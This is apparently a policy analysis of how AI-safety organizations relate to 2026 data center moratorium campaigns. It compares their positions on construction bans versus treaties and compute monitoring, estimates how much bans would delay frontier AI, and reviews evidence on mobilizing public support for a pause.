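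| Event in 2026 | Demand on data centers | Known role of PauseAI, PauseAI US or StopAI |
|---|---|---|
| London march, February 28 | None from the main organizers | PauseAI co-organized it |
| British days of action, February 27–28 | Moratorium on new AI data centers | None, apart from the London march |
| Humans First protests, July 18 | Openness and local benefits, no national moratorium | None |
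| Washington State, October 4 | Moratorium | None |
| Stop Dirty Data Centres protests in Europe, November 6–7 | Freeze on new large data centers | None |
| Humans in Control presentations, November 14 | None announced | None |

The "none" entries in this table are more certain for organizing the July protests than for attending them. It is fairly safe to say that no pause or stop group co-organized those protests, because a national group would almost certainly have advertised its role, and Humans First would have had to explain the partnership to its conservative supporters. But reporters visited only a handful of the 142 sites, so a PauseAI US volunteer could have attended at any of the others without being recorded. For Washington State and the November protests in Europe, no full list of partner organizations can be found, so a pause or stop group could even have had a formal role.

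On July 11, a week before the Humans First protests, Stop the AI Race held a separate march from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's headquarters. It demanded that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing frontier development if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the precision of this demand and would not have joined a march against AI in general. A joint march with data center opponents might have been larger, but Sloan probably would not have joined it.

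## Policy-focused safety organizations

ControlAI has publicly rejected a ban on building data centers in the United States. No pause or stop group is known to have done the same. ControlAI takes the danger at least as seriously as PauseAI does, since it wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere. It objects that a construction ban would restrict the wrong thing, and in only one country.

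The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety do not appear to have endorsed or opposed the Moratorium Act. It is unclear whether Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation have taken a position.

| Organization | Main demand | Position on data center construction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Worldwide prohibition on superintelligence | Rejects an American ban | It would not stop superintelligence and would weaken one country |
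| MIRI | Treaty that halts dangerous AI development | No known statement | None |
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibition on superintelligence, plus safety standards | Described the Moratorium Act without taking a side | None |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | National security measures and safety rules for developers | No known statement | None |
| Encode | Testing, transparency and liability laws | Not established | Not established |
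| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal safeguards, including testing and transparency | Not established | Not established |

### ControlAI's case against a construction ban

*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, rejects both a construction ban and the deregulation of AI. Leahy is the guest who told PauseCon that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb. The statement is undated, but it describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as recently announced, so they probably wrote it in spring 2026, soon after Sanders introduced his bill. It does not mention the bill or any local fight over data centers.

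Leahy and Alfour argue that companies such as OpenAI and Meta want superintelligence, and that data centers are only a means to it. A company that couldn't build data centers would spend the money on better algorithms. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73, a nearly 600-fold drop. If that trend continued, existing computers could run much stronger models, perhaps including superintelligence. Companies could also build in the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba would carry on.

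The GPT-2 figures show that repeating an old result has become cheap, but they don't show that a company can reach a new one without more computers. The argument that companies would move abroad is also weaker against the Moratorium Act than against a plain construction ban, because the Act would forbid exports of American AI chips to nearly every country. A company would struggle to fill a new data center in the Emirates. Leahy and Alfour do not discuss the export clause. Their point about China is stronger, because an American law cannot stop Chinese companies from using the chips they already have or can make at home.

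Leahy and Alfour also call a construction ban "unilateral disarmament". They distinguish superintelligence from its *precursors*, the computers, techniques and existing AI systems needed to build it. They would welcome a country banning superintelligence on its own, because a system nobody can control threatens the government that hosts it as much as anyone else. But armies, biologists and programmers use the precursors every day, and a country that gave up the precursors on its own would become weaker while its rivals kept building.

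ControlAI wants an international agreement whose restrictions start only when enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first without knowing whether others will follow. Inspectors would check that members complied. Countries that broke the rules could face sanctions, tariffs or, if they built data centers above a certain size, export controls. ControlAI would therefore accept limits on large data centers as part of a global deal.

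This reasoning has little relevance to most local campaigns. A county that rejects one project to protect its wells would not disarm the United States, and the developer will probably look for another county. ControlAI could oppose the Moratorium Act without having an opinion on a rezoning in Michigan.

### MIRI's treaty

MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

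In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher describes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict some research. He compares the proposal to past arms control agreements and admits that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly because inspectors would have to tell harmless from dangerous computing. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's chief executive has discussed chip tracking, training limits and inspections.

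MIRI's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, once asked for much more than Sanders does. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* reports on his 2023 article in *Time*, in which he called for capping computing power and tracking chip sales, and said that governments should be prepared to bomb data centers that broke the rules. He also wanted to shut down all existing large clusters, including military ones, whereas the Moratorium Act would leave them running.

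MIRI has not published a view on the Act, but it is unlikely to find it too extreme. It might object that the Act does not limit training, or that it binds only one country. Yudkowsky wanted immediate multinational agreements so that forbidden training could not move elsewhere. But MIRI may also welcome the Act as a sign that politicians are willing to give up some economic growth for safety.

### How a cap on computing differs from a ban on construction

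A computing cluster is a large set of chips wired together so they can work on one task. Governments could cap the total number of operations used to train a single model, or how fast a finished model may run. Monitoring is milder, since it only tells officials who is using a cluster and for what.

A treaty could combine the two. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory so they knew where large numbers of them were. Operators of clusters above a certain size would have to register them and declare big training runs in advance. Inspectors would check those declarations against the site's records and electricity use, and operators could not start a run above the cap. None of these steps would require a halt in construction, so a country could keep adding data centers as long as their owners used them for permitted work.

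California's legislature passed a modest version in 2024 as part of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The provision would have covered clusters able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes tens of thousands of top AI chips. Operators would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train one of the largest models. At full speed, a cluster of that size would exceed the limit in PauseAI's 2024 proposal in about 28 hours. An inspector with access to the operator's records might detect such a run, which a zoning board has no way to do.

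AI computing is easiest to monitor when it sits in a few enormous buildings. An article in the magazine Persuasion compares frontier data centers to small cities in electricity use and notes that anyone can find the centers from space. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data center in the United Arab Emirates between 2024 and 2025. Chip design is also concentrated, with most of the best designs coming from one American company, Nvidia.

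Construction limits could make inspection harder if they scattered the computers. A developer who wanted 500 megawatts in New York could build eleven sites of about 45 megawatts each, staying below the executive order's 50-megawatt threshold unless officials treated them as one project. Inspectors would have to visit eleven buildings, each of which would look much like an ordinary data center that stores photos and email. Splitting a training run between sites is slower and more expensive, but companies can do it. A ban would be worse still if it pushed construction into a country that refused inspectors.

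No policy organization is known to have used this argument against a moratorium. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an individual's essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument. It rejects a domestic construction ban in favor of a treaty against superintelligence, which inspectors would enforce by monitoring the computing in data centers.

A construction halt might also help inspectors, because the number of sites to watch would stop growing. The quarterly reports and inspections in the Moratorium Act would give a future treaty body a starting list of sites, but not yet any information about training. PauseAI concedes that big sites may not remain essential, and the Persuasion article warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. Yudkowsky wanted the cap to fall over time for the same reason.

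Concentrating data centers in a few large, visible sites would suit inspectors because the noise and power lines would be in a handful of places. People living near those sites would have little reason to like this arrangement, and they are the ones who fill council meetings.

### The Future of Life Institute and the Act it helped to inspire

Senator Sanders makes part of his case for the Moratorium Act by quoting two Future of Life Institute documents in the bill's findings, which his office published in *AI Data Center Moratorium*. The first is the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause. The second is an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that 50,000 people signed the statement.

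The Future of Life Institute's newsletter of April 1, 2026, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, lists the bill among the month's three main stories. It explains what the bill would do and why the sponsors think it urgent, and mentions that more than 100 communities already had similar measures. It does not ask readers to support or oppose the bill. The institute advertised seven more editions between May and November, and none of their headlines mention data centers, though a headline covers only a small part of an issue.

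The Future of Life Institute seems to accept that data centers matter. On *Take action*, its page for volunteers, it tells visitors to expect AI capabilities to keep accelerating as companies "build ever-larger data centers". Someone who believes this and wants superintelligence prohibited has an obvious reason to favor a construction halt. The institute has not explained why it hasn't endorsed one.

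Party politics may be part of the answer. In the same April newsletter, the institute said it was hiring staff to build bipartisan networks in Congress. It had also just begun working with Florida state agencies, on the orders of Republican Governor Ron DeSantis, to address psychological harm from chatbots. Publicly endorsing a bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could have made both harder.

But this explanation is weaker than it looks, because data centers do not divide Americans neatly by party. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) observes that the debate about superintelligence cuts across the usual left-right lines and that data center politics has begun to do the same. It mentions both Sanders and Steve Bannon in connection with data centers. The institute itself used the question of what "Bernie and Bannon" agree on to present a gathering it held in Washington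 in autumn 2026. Since it was comfortable with that headline, it could probably have survived supporting a moratorium.

### Groups that want testing, transparency and liability

The Center for AI Safety warned of extinction from AI in 2023, but its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does not campaign for a general halt and presents AI mainly as a national security problem. The fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, endorses the center's *Superintelligence Strategy* in *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025, covers how superintelligent AI could upset the balance of power between nations. It recommends that rival states deter each other from racing for dominance, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies.

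A unilateral construction halt would fit poorly with that last recommendation, so the center and the fund are unlikely to endorse the Moratorium Act. Neither appears to have commented on it.

Encode, founded by young activists, co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Action Fund and another group. Besides the rule on clusters, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and test for severe dangers. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for federal safeguards. Its president, Brad Carson, also runs Public First Action.

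These laws regulate developers but would let them keep building, so supporters of the laws don't directly need a moratorium. They might still like the Moratorium Act as a way to force Congress to create a federal review of AI products, but they would also have to accept its environmental and labor conditions and fight the whole construction industry.

Some of these groups' allies have also campaigned against Sanders' allies. Understanding AI reports that a super PAC led by Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee in her March 2026 primary in North Carolina, where she narrowly beat a challenger Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, was running for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Neither race was about data centers, but such contests make it harder for the two camps to trust each other.

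### Persuading officials and persuading crowds

A policy organization can succeed by convincing a fairly small number of officials, and ControlAI wrote its statement on data centers for such readers. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies publish valuable research and do not require security clearances, and they point out that nobody would let Lockheed Martin give away the plans for a fighter jet. They do not mention water or electricity bills. The approach has had some success in Britain. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, credits ControlAI in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as one of the groups behind the demand for a prohibition. He wants Britain to lead the way toward a pause on the most advanced models.

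Activist groups mostly need volunteers and voters, but their audience overlaps with that of the policy organizations. PauseAI US sends constituents to the same congressional offices. Michaël Trazzi, who led the Stop the AI Race protest in March, told Understanding AI that he wanted a demand Anthropic's employees could support, rather than the largest possible anti-AI protest. About 200 people came, compared with around 25 at earlier American protests about AI safety.

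Allying with data center opponents would be riskier for an organization that depends on officials' trust. If its partners exaggerated how much water data centers use, a skeptical staffer could reasonably doubt the organization's other claims. The LessWrong essay makes the related argument that the main danger of a moratorium is that it would set back the movement for a treaty, not that it would fail to slow AI.

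Industry groups have given officials another reason to be suspicious. According to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), pro-AI groups said in June that they had been tracking a barrage of social media posts against data centers, which they believed came from bots run by China, its proxies and other countries. Even if the claim is mostly wrong, it would be awkward for ControlAI, which tells Americans that its plan would not help China. PauseAI has the same worry but less standing in security circles to lose.

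Data center opponents have their own reasons to avoid AI safety organizations. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders' remarks on existential risk were alienating some people on the labor left. A residents' group that wants to seem reasonable at a zoning hearing would also not want an ally who once suggested bombing data centers.

Policy-focused organizations differ from pause and stop groups more in their methods than in their demands. ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all want superintelligence prohibited, which puts them closer to PauseAI than to Encode. MIRI's plan is probably as strict as anything PauseAI proposes. But a strong demand about AI doesn't predict support for a halt on data center construction, since ControlAI wants a prohibition and also wrote the clearest refusal to support a halt.

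Policy organizations also use public anger, though it is more useful to groups that need a crowd. In *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, the Future of Life Institute announced advertisements featuring stories from ordinary Americans, meant to show that politicians were ignoring their constituents on AI. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, talked about lost jobs, AI's intrusion into private life and its influence on children, and said the campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human."

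Like the job losses that PauseAI campaigns on, these grievances are about AI itself rather than data centers. The institute may have chosen them for that reason, though data centers were not yet a national issue when it began working on some of these themes.

### Do activists join and policy bodies abstain?

Whether an organization focuses on activism or policy is a poor guide to whether it has joined the data center movement.

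Activist groups have mostly not joined the opposition to data centers. PauseAI helped organize the London march that others counted as a data center protest, but none of PauseAI, PauseAI US, or StopAI is known to have endorsed a moratorium. Among policy organizations, ControlAI has argued against a construction ban. The Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First, which coordinated protests at 142 sites after the two had separated.

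Lobbying and street protest also overlap. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in front of Anthropic's headquarters and told the crowd, "This technology threatens everybody's life", so disdain for protest does not explain why MIRI avoids data center protests.

Both kinds of group have also signed the same document. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI next to those of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen. According to the Future of Life Institute, its 33 principles cover keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding AI companies responsible, among other things. Endorsing broad principles commits an organization to much less than endorsing a bill does, so the declaration shows only that these organizations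 are willing to appear together.

The groups' views on whether one country should act alone explain more about their positions. PauseAI and ControlAI use different methods but give similar reasons for caution about data center opposition. Both want an international agreement and fear that a halt in one country would discredit the idea or weaken that country. Someone who thinks that one country has to start, and that others might follow, has much less reason to refuse to support the opposition. This doesn't explain the Future of Life Institute's neutrality, and MIRI has said too little to show whether the explanation fits its position.

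ControlAI's reasoning also implies a mixed view of the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September. Leahy and Alfour favor national bans on superintelligence, so they would probably support the bill's main provision. But the bill would also pause other advanced AI development only in the United States, and they would presumably object that the country would be giving up precursors to superintelligence while its rivals kept theirs.

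Some data center opponents have moved toward the safety organizations. On November 13, 2026, Food & Water Watch, which had started the campaign for a national moratorium, published an appeal to restrain the technology itself. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) describes the advances of companies like Anthropic as a huge threat to the economy, democracy and the planet, and calls for political leaders to take control. These concerns fall short of extinction but go well beyond electricity bills. A policy organization seeking a partner among data center opponents would now find Food & Water Watch easier to talk to than a year earlier.

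People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether to engage with data center opponents. Andy Masley, a writer who corrects false claims about data centers' environmental effects, sees the backlash as a chance to get more people thinking about AI but doubts that it will help safety on its own. The LessWrong post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* favors an alliance, although its author doesn't think a moratorium is good policy. The author imagines asking a relative who is a county commissioner to add to a data center ban a clause forbidding AI companies to offer untested models in the county. A county would find this very hard to enforce against a website, but the clause would put a demand about AI models into local law. No data center moratorium that its sponsors describe as a land-use measure has done that.

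## Whether blocking data centers slows frontier AI

A one-year ban in a single state would probably delay frontier AI by hours or days. A national moratorium that also cut off exports of AI chips might delay it by several months for each year the moratorium lasted. Both estimates are rough, mainly because nobody knows how much of the blocked capacity companies would build elsewhere, or how quickly.

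### Why a refusal might matter

Companies have improved their models partly by training them with more computing power, which requires buildings and electricity. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the record capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months. At that pace, the record grows about 3.3-fold in a year, so a company that fell a year behind the trend would have less than a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had at its largest site.

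The biggest sites are also slow to replace. Epoch AI describes a plan by the developer Crusoe to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, and estimates a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion cluster. If a county refused such a campus after the developer had arranged the power, starting again elsewhere could take a long time.

Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" in an October 2025 securities filing among the risks that might delay its infrastructure. Companies put almost anything that could go wrong in these filings, so this is weak evidence that opposition has harmed Microsoft much.

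Blocked projects could also slow AI by making computing more expensive. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites one estimate that 41% of planned American capacity is in states backing a pause, and another that about half of planned additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. MacCarthy and Klaus expect slower growth in supply to raise the cost of training. Companies would then worry less about losing customers to a rival's next model, so they could all spend less on training and use more of their chips for inference, which brings in the revenue.

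Some opponents of a moratorium agree that it would slow AI. Koopman and Frazier regard computing as the foundation of AI development, and they write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI." They are criticizing the federal Moratorium Act, so they have a reason to make its effects sound large. The Act would also impose a national halt, which could slow AI even if a county's refusal did not.

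### Where refused projects go

Masley thinks that most state and local opposition only changes where companies build. A training data center mostly needs power and empty land, and the United States has plenty of both, though power is scarcer. When one county rejects a project, others are usually competing for it. He has the impression that the big AI companies rarely fight local opponents and instead go elsewhere. They also seem to spend little of their revenue on countering the backlash, which he takes as a sign that it doesn't worry them much.

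Some supporters of a moratorium describe the same pattern. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that developers have responded to local opposition by targeting neighboring districts with weaker protections, citing a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. The institute concludes that the federal government should act, while Masley concludes that local campaigns do little for AI safety. They have opposite aims but both report displacement, which is fairly good evidence that it happens, though neither says what fraction of projects move.

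Projects can also leave the country. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points to Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while construction continued in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of that money would have gone there anyway, and Singapore is a small island with cheaper land next door, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen in a country the size of the United States. But other governments want these projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, advises countries that struggle to attract AI infrastructure to clear permitting backlogs and grid queues and set up fast-track reviews.

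A company can also expand a site it already has. In July 2026, around the time New York imposed its moratorium, Meta announced that its Louisiana campus would have 5 gigawatts of capacity, up from a planned 2, as Whizy Kim reported for Tech Brew. The additional 3 gigawatts equal sixty data centers at New York's 50-megawatt threshold, or twelve campuses like the one Natelli Investments gave up in North Carolina.

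A refusal slows a company even less if something else would have held up the site. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power shortages and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoriums are. If a developer would have waited two years for a grid connection, a one-year moratorium during that wait might not delay it at all. And if chips are the scarcest input, a company can install them wherever it has spare power.

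### Training campuses and inference buildings

Masley also argues that local opposition mostly affects data centers that aren't used for frontier training. He estimates that this training takes place at about a dozen campuses. These are often far from large numbers of residents who might block them, though he names xAI's Colossus in Memphis as an exception. He says blocking one of these campuses would matter more, but to his knowledge nobody has.

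This record may partly reflect how people count sites. Epoch AI says its dataset of frontier sites covers American facilities where public confirmation or strong evidence points to a training cluster. A campus that a county rejected at the planning stage would never host a cluster, so it would not appear in the dataset. Opponents could have stopped a future training site without anyone knowing what it was for. But if they had stopped many, the size of the largest data center would probably not be doubling every seven months.

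Masley expects that if the blocked data centers are mostly for inference, AI will become slower, more expensive and less available to ordinary people, while training continues almost unaffected. He thinks this would be bad for safety, because the models would keep improving while the public had less experience of what they could do.

MacCarthy and Klaus instead expect companies short of chips to protect inference and cut back on training. The same chips can often do both jobs, so each company would have to choose. Anthropic's choices in 2026 partly support both sides. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was turning to Elon Musk for computing power and said the addition would help expand capacity for paying subscribers, who had been complaining about usage limits. The shortage had already affected those subscribers, as Masley would predict. But Anthropic then assigned at least part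 of its new supply to them, so training does not automatically get every additional chip.

A company would probably let users wait rather than take chips from training if it believes its next model will win the market, but not if it needs revenue to pay for its chips. Blocking inference buildings could therefore slow training at some companies, but less than blocking training campuses would.

### A calculation of the delay

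A simple formula shows which of these disagreements matter most:

delay = *s* × (1 − *d*) × *T* × *e*

Here *s* is the share of new computing capacity that a ban blocks, *d* is the fraction of the blocked capacity that companies build elsewhere without losing time, *T* is the length of the ban, and *e* is the share of AI progress that would stop if companies added no computing power. The rest of the progress comes from better algorithms, data and software around the models.

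An average state has one-fiftieth (2%) of new data center capacity. If it banned data centers for 365 days, none of the blocked projects moved, and half of AI progress depended on new computing, the delay would be 0.02 × 1 × 365 × 0.5 = 3.65 days, or about 88 hours. If companies built 90% of the blocked capacity elsewhere, the delay would fall to about 9 hours.

The table applies the formula to larger bans. Every row assumes a ban of one year and a sensitivity of 0.5.

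| One-year ban | Share blocked (*s*) | Fraction displaced (*d*) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average state, nothing moves | 2% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) | 88 hours |
| Average state, most projects move | 2% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) | 9 hours |
| Texas, nothing moves | 25% (reported) | 0% (assumed) | 46 days |
| Texas, most projects move | 25% (reported) | 90% (assumed) | 5 days |
| Every state backing a pause | 41% (estimated) | 70% (assumed) | 22 days |
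| Whole country, chip exports continue | 80% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 73 days |
| Whole country, with export controls | 100% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 146 days |

*Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites CNN's figure for Texas's share of the planned American AI buildout. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the 41% estimate. Both are shares of American plans, so using them as shares of all new capacity slightly overstates the delay.

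Moving data centers to other states should get harder as more states ban them. If every state backing a pause banned data centers and 70% of the blocked capacity moved elsewhere in the country, the remaining states would have to build about 50% more than they had planned. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, an August 2026 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, similarly argued that bans in a few states like New York would not affect AI progress because the industry would go to places like Texas, but that bans in almost every state could have major consequences.

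In the last row, the blocked share rises to 100% because the export ban in the Moratorium Act would also stop most new foreign sites from getting American chips. The remaining 20% allows for smuggling, chips made elsewhere and sites that escape the law. That fraction would probably grow if the halt lasted years. Asterisk warns that long-running export controls can push countries such as China to develop more efficient chips and their own supply chains.

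The other large unknown is sensitivity, the share of AI progress that depends on new computing. If that share were a tenth instead of one-half, the national halt with export controls would delay AI by 29 days a year instead of 146. The share could also be above one-half, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow progress on algorithms too.

The formula also assumes that a displaced project opens on time, which favors Masley's side of the argument. If each move instead delayed a project by six months, the 90% of blocked capacity that moved would add 0.02 × 0.9 × 182.5 × 0.5 = 1.6 days for the average state, and the total delay would be about two days instead of nine hours. Opponents who cannot stop a project for good may therefore have more effect by making it start over. But a large company probably considers several sites at once, and if it has a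 spare one ready, the move might cause very little delay.

Bans on new permits mostly affect buildings that would open years later, and Brookings notes that moratoriums will not slow projects already under way. After a ban ended, developers who had used the time to arrange money, designs and power could build faster and make up some of the lost time.

### Narayanan's estimate of 5 to 10 hours

Masley cites a much smaller figure from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, assuming companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley calls that assumption "pretty unrealistic", so he thinks the true delay would be even shorter. Narayanan's own statement of the estimate cannot be found, and Masley does not explain how it was calculated.

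With no displacement, the formula gives 88 hours for an average state, roughly nine to eighteen times as much. A year has 8,760 hours, so Narayanan's range requires the share blocked multiplied by the sensitivity to be between 0.06% and 0.11%. There are several ways to get there:

- He may have had a small state in mind. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the state would need only 0.11% to 0.23% of new capacity.
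- He may think progress depends very little on new computing. For a state with 2% of new capacity, the sensitivity would have to be about 0.03 to 0.06.
- He may have counted only the part of a year's construction that a one-year ban would catch, since many sites would already have their permits.

The second possibility would fit his general view of AI. According to MacCarthy and Klaus, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology and that the key question is how businesses fit it into their processes, which will take decades. If "AI progress" means that kind of adoption, blocking a few data centers would hardly affect it. People who want a pause are more worried about how capable the best model is.

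The estimate is plausible for a state where companies build little, but it looks far too low for Texas. Texas has a quarter of the buildout, so the estimate would be right only if the sensitivity were below half a percent, which is hard to reconcile with how much AI companies are paying for computing.

### What happened in Texas in late 2026

Texas came closest to testing the argument. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for reelection, ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and paused approvals to power up new large ones. About 300 large projects faced possible delays, but many others were not covered, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On September 21 he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data center projects. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval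 for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described this as the latest in a series of escalating efforts before the November election.

The freeze on environmental permits lasted about eight weeks. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that some construction permits still got through the agency's automated filing system. After two advocacy groups found them in October, the agency suspended 17 approvals and switched to paper applications. Abbott lost to Democrat Gina Hinojosa on November 3, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again.

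One of the first approvals after the freeze was an air permit for a 750-megawatt gas plant that would serve SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley. SpaceX's AI business develops frontier models, so this is the closest known case to a state measure delaying a possible frontier training site, though it is unclear whether SpaceX would train models there or whether the freeze delayed the permit. The Stargate campus in Abilene was under construction in late August, and there is no known report that the freeze stopped work there.

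Even if none of the blocked capacity had moved elsewhere, an eight-week halt in Texas would have delayed frontier AI by only about 7 days (0.25 × 56 × 0.5). The actual delay was surely smaller, since some capacity did move and the pause did not cover every project.

Hinojosa could impose a longer one. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections. Mesa notes that bills passed in the spring would generally not take effect until September 1. If the moratorium lasted until then (225 days), the formula gives a delay of 28 days with no displacement and about 3 days with 90% displacement. But she has tried to reassure businesses since winning, so she may settle for less than a full halt.

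As of late 2026, there is no confirmed case of local opponents permanently blocking a frontier training campus. Companies do not always disclose what a site is for, so one could have been blocked without being identified.

### Which belief supports which choice

If blocked data center projects relocate slowly or not at all, people who want to slow AI have a good reason to join local fights, but which projects they oppose matters a great deal. Delaying a gigawatt training campus could set one company back by months, while delaying a 60-megawatt inference building would mostly inconvenience its customers. Texas is also worth more effort than a state where companies are building few data centers.

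Masley's argument implies that if most blocked projects quickly relocate, only a national measure with export controls would have a substantial effect. He says he would most likely turn out to be wrong if the backlash led to a nationwide halt combined with tight export controls that kept China from catching up, which he thinks might be good policy. AI Now wants a federal halt because blocked projects can move elsewhere, but its aim is to protect communities. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez base their case for a national halt on the belief that it would allow time to make AI safe.

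ControlAI argues that better algorithms would make up for missing computers, which implies a low sensitivity in the formula. If ControlAI is right, neither local fights nor the Moratorium Act would achieve much, and governments would have to restrict AI systems directly.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks, wants to restrict chips instead. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, calls for an international moratorium on AI development and says a halt on new data centers "isn't enough". He and his coauthors propose that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and make chips that can only run approved models. They estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. This would avoid the displacement problem because the new chips couldn't train models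 wherever they were installed. Companies could still build as many inference data centers as they liked, which would not satisfy residents who oppose having data centers nearby.

Residents and groups such as Food & Water Watch can oppose a data center without holding any of these beliefs, because blocking it locally is a win for them even if the project moves elsewhere.

PauseAI, PauseAI US and StopAI are not known to have said whether they think local refusals slow AI. PauseAI's proposed treaty depends on the idea that governments can hold AI back by controlling chips and large training runs, so the group presumably thinks computing power is important to AI progress. Its main question about a local campaign would then be whether the blocked data center would be built elsewhere. A national moratorium might slow AI much more, but PauseAI would still object to asking one country to stop alone.

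## Whether data center campaigns build support for a pause

A data center campaign that doesn't slow AI could still help the pause movement if residents who join the campaign later come to support a pause. No published study appears to have tracked whether they do. The closest evidence suggests that people are much more willing to act over environmental harm than over the risk of extinction, but also that most data center opponents are not thinking about advanced AI when they object.

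### Social Change Lab's trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran the most relevant experiment. It gave 3,467 British adults randomly assigned arguments about the harms of AI and measured how willing they were to act. The 11 arguments included environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance, and human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

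Environmental harm came first and extinction last, according to Social Change Lab's summary in Waging Nonviolence. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked well below the environment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives four scores from the trial's index of willingness to act:

| Argument | Score |
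|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the strongest argument. If so, the score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Neither account gives effect sizes in ordinary units, such as the percentage of each group that signed something, so the practical difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring arguments could be large or small.

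If each participant read one argument and the trial's 11 groups were equal in size, each group had about 315 people. If about a quarter of each group signed a petition, the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by roughly 7 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap between the environment and extinction arguments is therefore probably more reliable than the order of those ranked in the middle.

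More than a quarter of participants in the trial also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the researchers could not assign anger at random, so people already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry.

Social Change Lab listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund appeal for money to run the research. According to Waging Nonviolence, campaigns about data centers and AI have received over a third of the fund's grants for 2026, so the fund has an interest in the result. Nothing suggests that it influenced the trial.

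### From willingness to act to support for a pause

The petition is the most encouraging detail for pause groups because it asked for AI regulation rather than cleaner data centers. If people who had read about environmental harm were more likely to sign it, worry about water can turn into support for rules on AI. But neither of the two accounts breaks down the signatures by which argument people read. Regulation is also a much weaker demand than a pause, and many people who want testing and disclosure rules would oppose a halt.

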